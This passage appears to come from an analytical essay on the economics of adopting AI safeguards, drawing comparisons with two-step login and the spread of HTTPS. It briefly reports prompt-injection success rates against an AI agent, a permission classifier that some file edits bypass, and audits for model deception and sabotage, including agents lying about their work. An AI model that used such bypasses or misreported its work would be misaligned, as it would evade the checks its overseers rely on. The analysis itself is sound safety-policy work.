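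This concentration speeds up adoption of any safeguard a developer can add alone, such as monitoring or testing. It helps much less with narrow permissions, which depend on the operators of many separate tools, or with image marks, which depend on platforms.

Companies also copy one another. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. They worry that some will now use Anthropic's weaker promises as an excuse to weaken their own. A few decisions can therefore spread a safeguard or remove it equally quickly. A flaw in a widely used safeguard also exposes everyone who relies on it.

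### Much of the harm falls on third parties

Two-step login and approval prompts mainly protect their users, whereas the other four AI safeguards mainly protect third parties, so developers have less reason to adopt those four.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when a company will release an AI system that may be unsafe. The company pays only part of any damage, but it also receives only part of the benefit, since users gain too. They show that a company without rivals will choose the best time for society if these two shares match:

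harm to others ÷ the company's own liability = benefit to users ÷ the company's profit

Suppose that a safe release would earn the developer $100 million and be worth another $200 million to users, while an unsafe one would cause $900 million of damage. If the only choice is whether to release, society gains as long as the chance of an unsafe outcome is below 25 per cent. A developer liable for $300 million of the damage would also release only below 25 per cent. A developer liable for only $90 million would accept a risk of up to 53 per cent, and so would have little reason to pay for safeguards that reduce that risk.

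### The protective effect is poorly measured

Microsoft could estimate that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by about 99 per cent because attackers break into many accounts in much the same way. The worst AI harms are rare and varied, which makes a safeguard's effect on them harder to measure. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of a harm that otherwise occurs once in a million sessions. If a company ran a million sessions with the safeguard and a million without, it would expect half an incident in the first group and one in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

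Most of the evidence on AI safeguards comes from artificial attacks. In the Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer. OpenAI's automated check cut that to 5.83 per cent, a reduction of about 69 per cent. The results for Claude are weaker evidence that such checks work, because Claude resisted nearly every attack without one. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI had just released a newer version of its check.

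Results can also change with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported, largely because some file edits bypass the classifier. Some failures do not appear in tests at all. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, OpenAI's Sheahan (2026) writes that developers can learn only so much in a lab before release.

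Weak evidence mostly slows adoption, because a safety team cannot tell its managers what the spending would achieve. But poor measurement can also keep an ineffective safeguard in place. For example, Claude Code asked users for approval by default long before Anthropic published evidence of how poorly people review approval prompts.

### Models change within months

A website that stored passwords properly in 2012 could keep much the same system for years, but AI developers have to revise their safeguards far more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, after four in the previous two and a half years.

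A developer that replaces its AI model every few months has regular opportunities to add safeguards, whereas old software was among the biggest obstacles to adopting better logins. The cost of a safeguard can also fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's filters.

But the developer must retest each safeguard on each new model, so some of the work of adopting it has to be repeated. This is worst for slow methods that depend on people, such as laboratory trials. Permission checks are least affected, since they do not depend on the model.

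### What happened when web encryption became free

Some security measures, such as HTTPS, have spread quickly. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key.

Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe how hard it used to be to get and install a certificate. In 2015, the five largest suppliers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind. Administrators often took over an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work when it expired. A 2013 study found that only 45 per cent of certificates were set up correctly.

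Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automatic. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, passes an automated check that it controls the site's name, installs the certificate and later renews it, without any action by visitors. Certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage administrators to automate renewal.

Encryption then spread far faster than two-step login had. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reports a smaller rise among Firefox users worldwide, from below 30 to about 80 per cent in roughly five years.

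Free certificates explain only part of the increase. Aas and colleagues, who built the service that issues them, credit it with significant growth in the number of sites that use HTTPS. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura, 2016) found that in its first year the service was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market, where price and complexity should matter most. But only 3.6 per cent of the encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version relied on its certificates. Most traffic goes to large sites, which could already afford certificates and mostly kept buying them.

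Large sites must have had other reasons to encrypt. Aertsen and colleagues mention an "encryption rush" after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Browsers also added pressure. Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), though this cannot explain earlier growth in encryption.

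*Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54 per cent of the domains that had obtained a free certificate were using it. Some hosting companies helped by setting up certificates automatically for all their customers. By 2019, the largest of these accounted for 34 per cent of the site names Let's Encrypt covered.

Progress has since largely stalled. Thompson and colleagues found that most of the remaining unencrypted visits in Chrome were to private addresses, such as a company's internal pages, where certificates are still hard to get. They also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. For many, switching wasn't especially hard but had "not received attention". Google planned to make Chrome warn users by default before they open an unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026.

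Auto mode and Anthropic's cheaper filters are the AI safeguards most like free certificates, because they work automatically and a single company can switch them on for everyone. But browser makers could see which sites lacked encryption and warn visitors, whereas nobody is in a position to warn customers that a developer does not monitor its agents.

### Do developers lack incentives, or is there too much friction?

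In 2012, Bonneau and colleagues left business incentives off their list of benefits. They acknowledged the gap, noting that others blamed the failure of OpenID, an early form of single sign-on, mainly on websites having little reason to accept it. Several economists now make a similar argument about AI safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect a net loss from winning.

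Choi and colleagues find that competition can either speed up or delay releases. The first company to release gains users and data, which can lead both companies to release too early. But a company can also wait and learn from its rival's mistakes, as websites could with new logins, so releases may come later than would be best for the two companies together. These models show how competition could weaken safety, but they do not measure how much it has.

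Developers' own explanations are more direct evidence. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's actions fit this explanation fairly well, though a company that has just weakened a promise has an obvious reason to blame its rivals. Anthropic says it adopted its current safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs", and it now leaves some of the more demanding ones to collective action. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic will try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

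Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has improved safety. He cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in models. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved substantially on it during 2025. xAI, which faced the same competition, was "a different story altogether".

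Rinehart doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. His argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that lies about its work, and weaker for harm to strangers. Auto mode fits this pattern because it has a selling point besides safety. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

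OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain by competition alone. thezvi quotes Sam Altman as saying in August that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI gave up training time while its rivals continued, but its own agents had just caused a public scandal, so it was also protecting itself.

Incentives and friction are really two parts of the same decision. Herley's rule was that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer counts only the share of that harm it would bear itself, *s*:

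cost < *s* × Δ*p* × *H*

Suppose a filter would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year, a tenth of which the developer would otherwise bear. The filter is then worth $5 million a year to the developer. Anthropic's 2025 filters would add $23.7 million to an annual computing bill of $100 million, and the 2026 version would add about $1 million. The developer would reject the older filters and adopt the newer ones, even though its incentives had not changed. If it had to bear all the harm, it would adopt either.

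This suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. If a safeguard is already cheap and easy to add and companies still leave it out, friction is a poor explanation. Visible labels on AI images are the clearest example, since adding a logo takes little work. Unpublished safety results are another, because a developer that has already run the tests could publish a summary at little expense. Friction better explains why OpenAI's monitoring missed the unusual set-ups, since the company wanted to cover them. Both causes limit the use of narrow permissions for agents.
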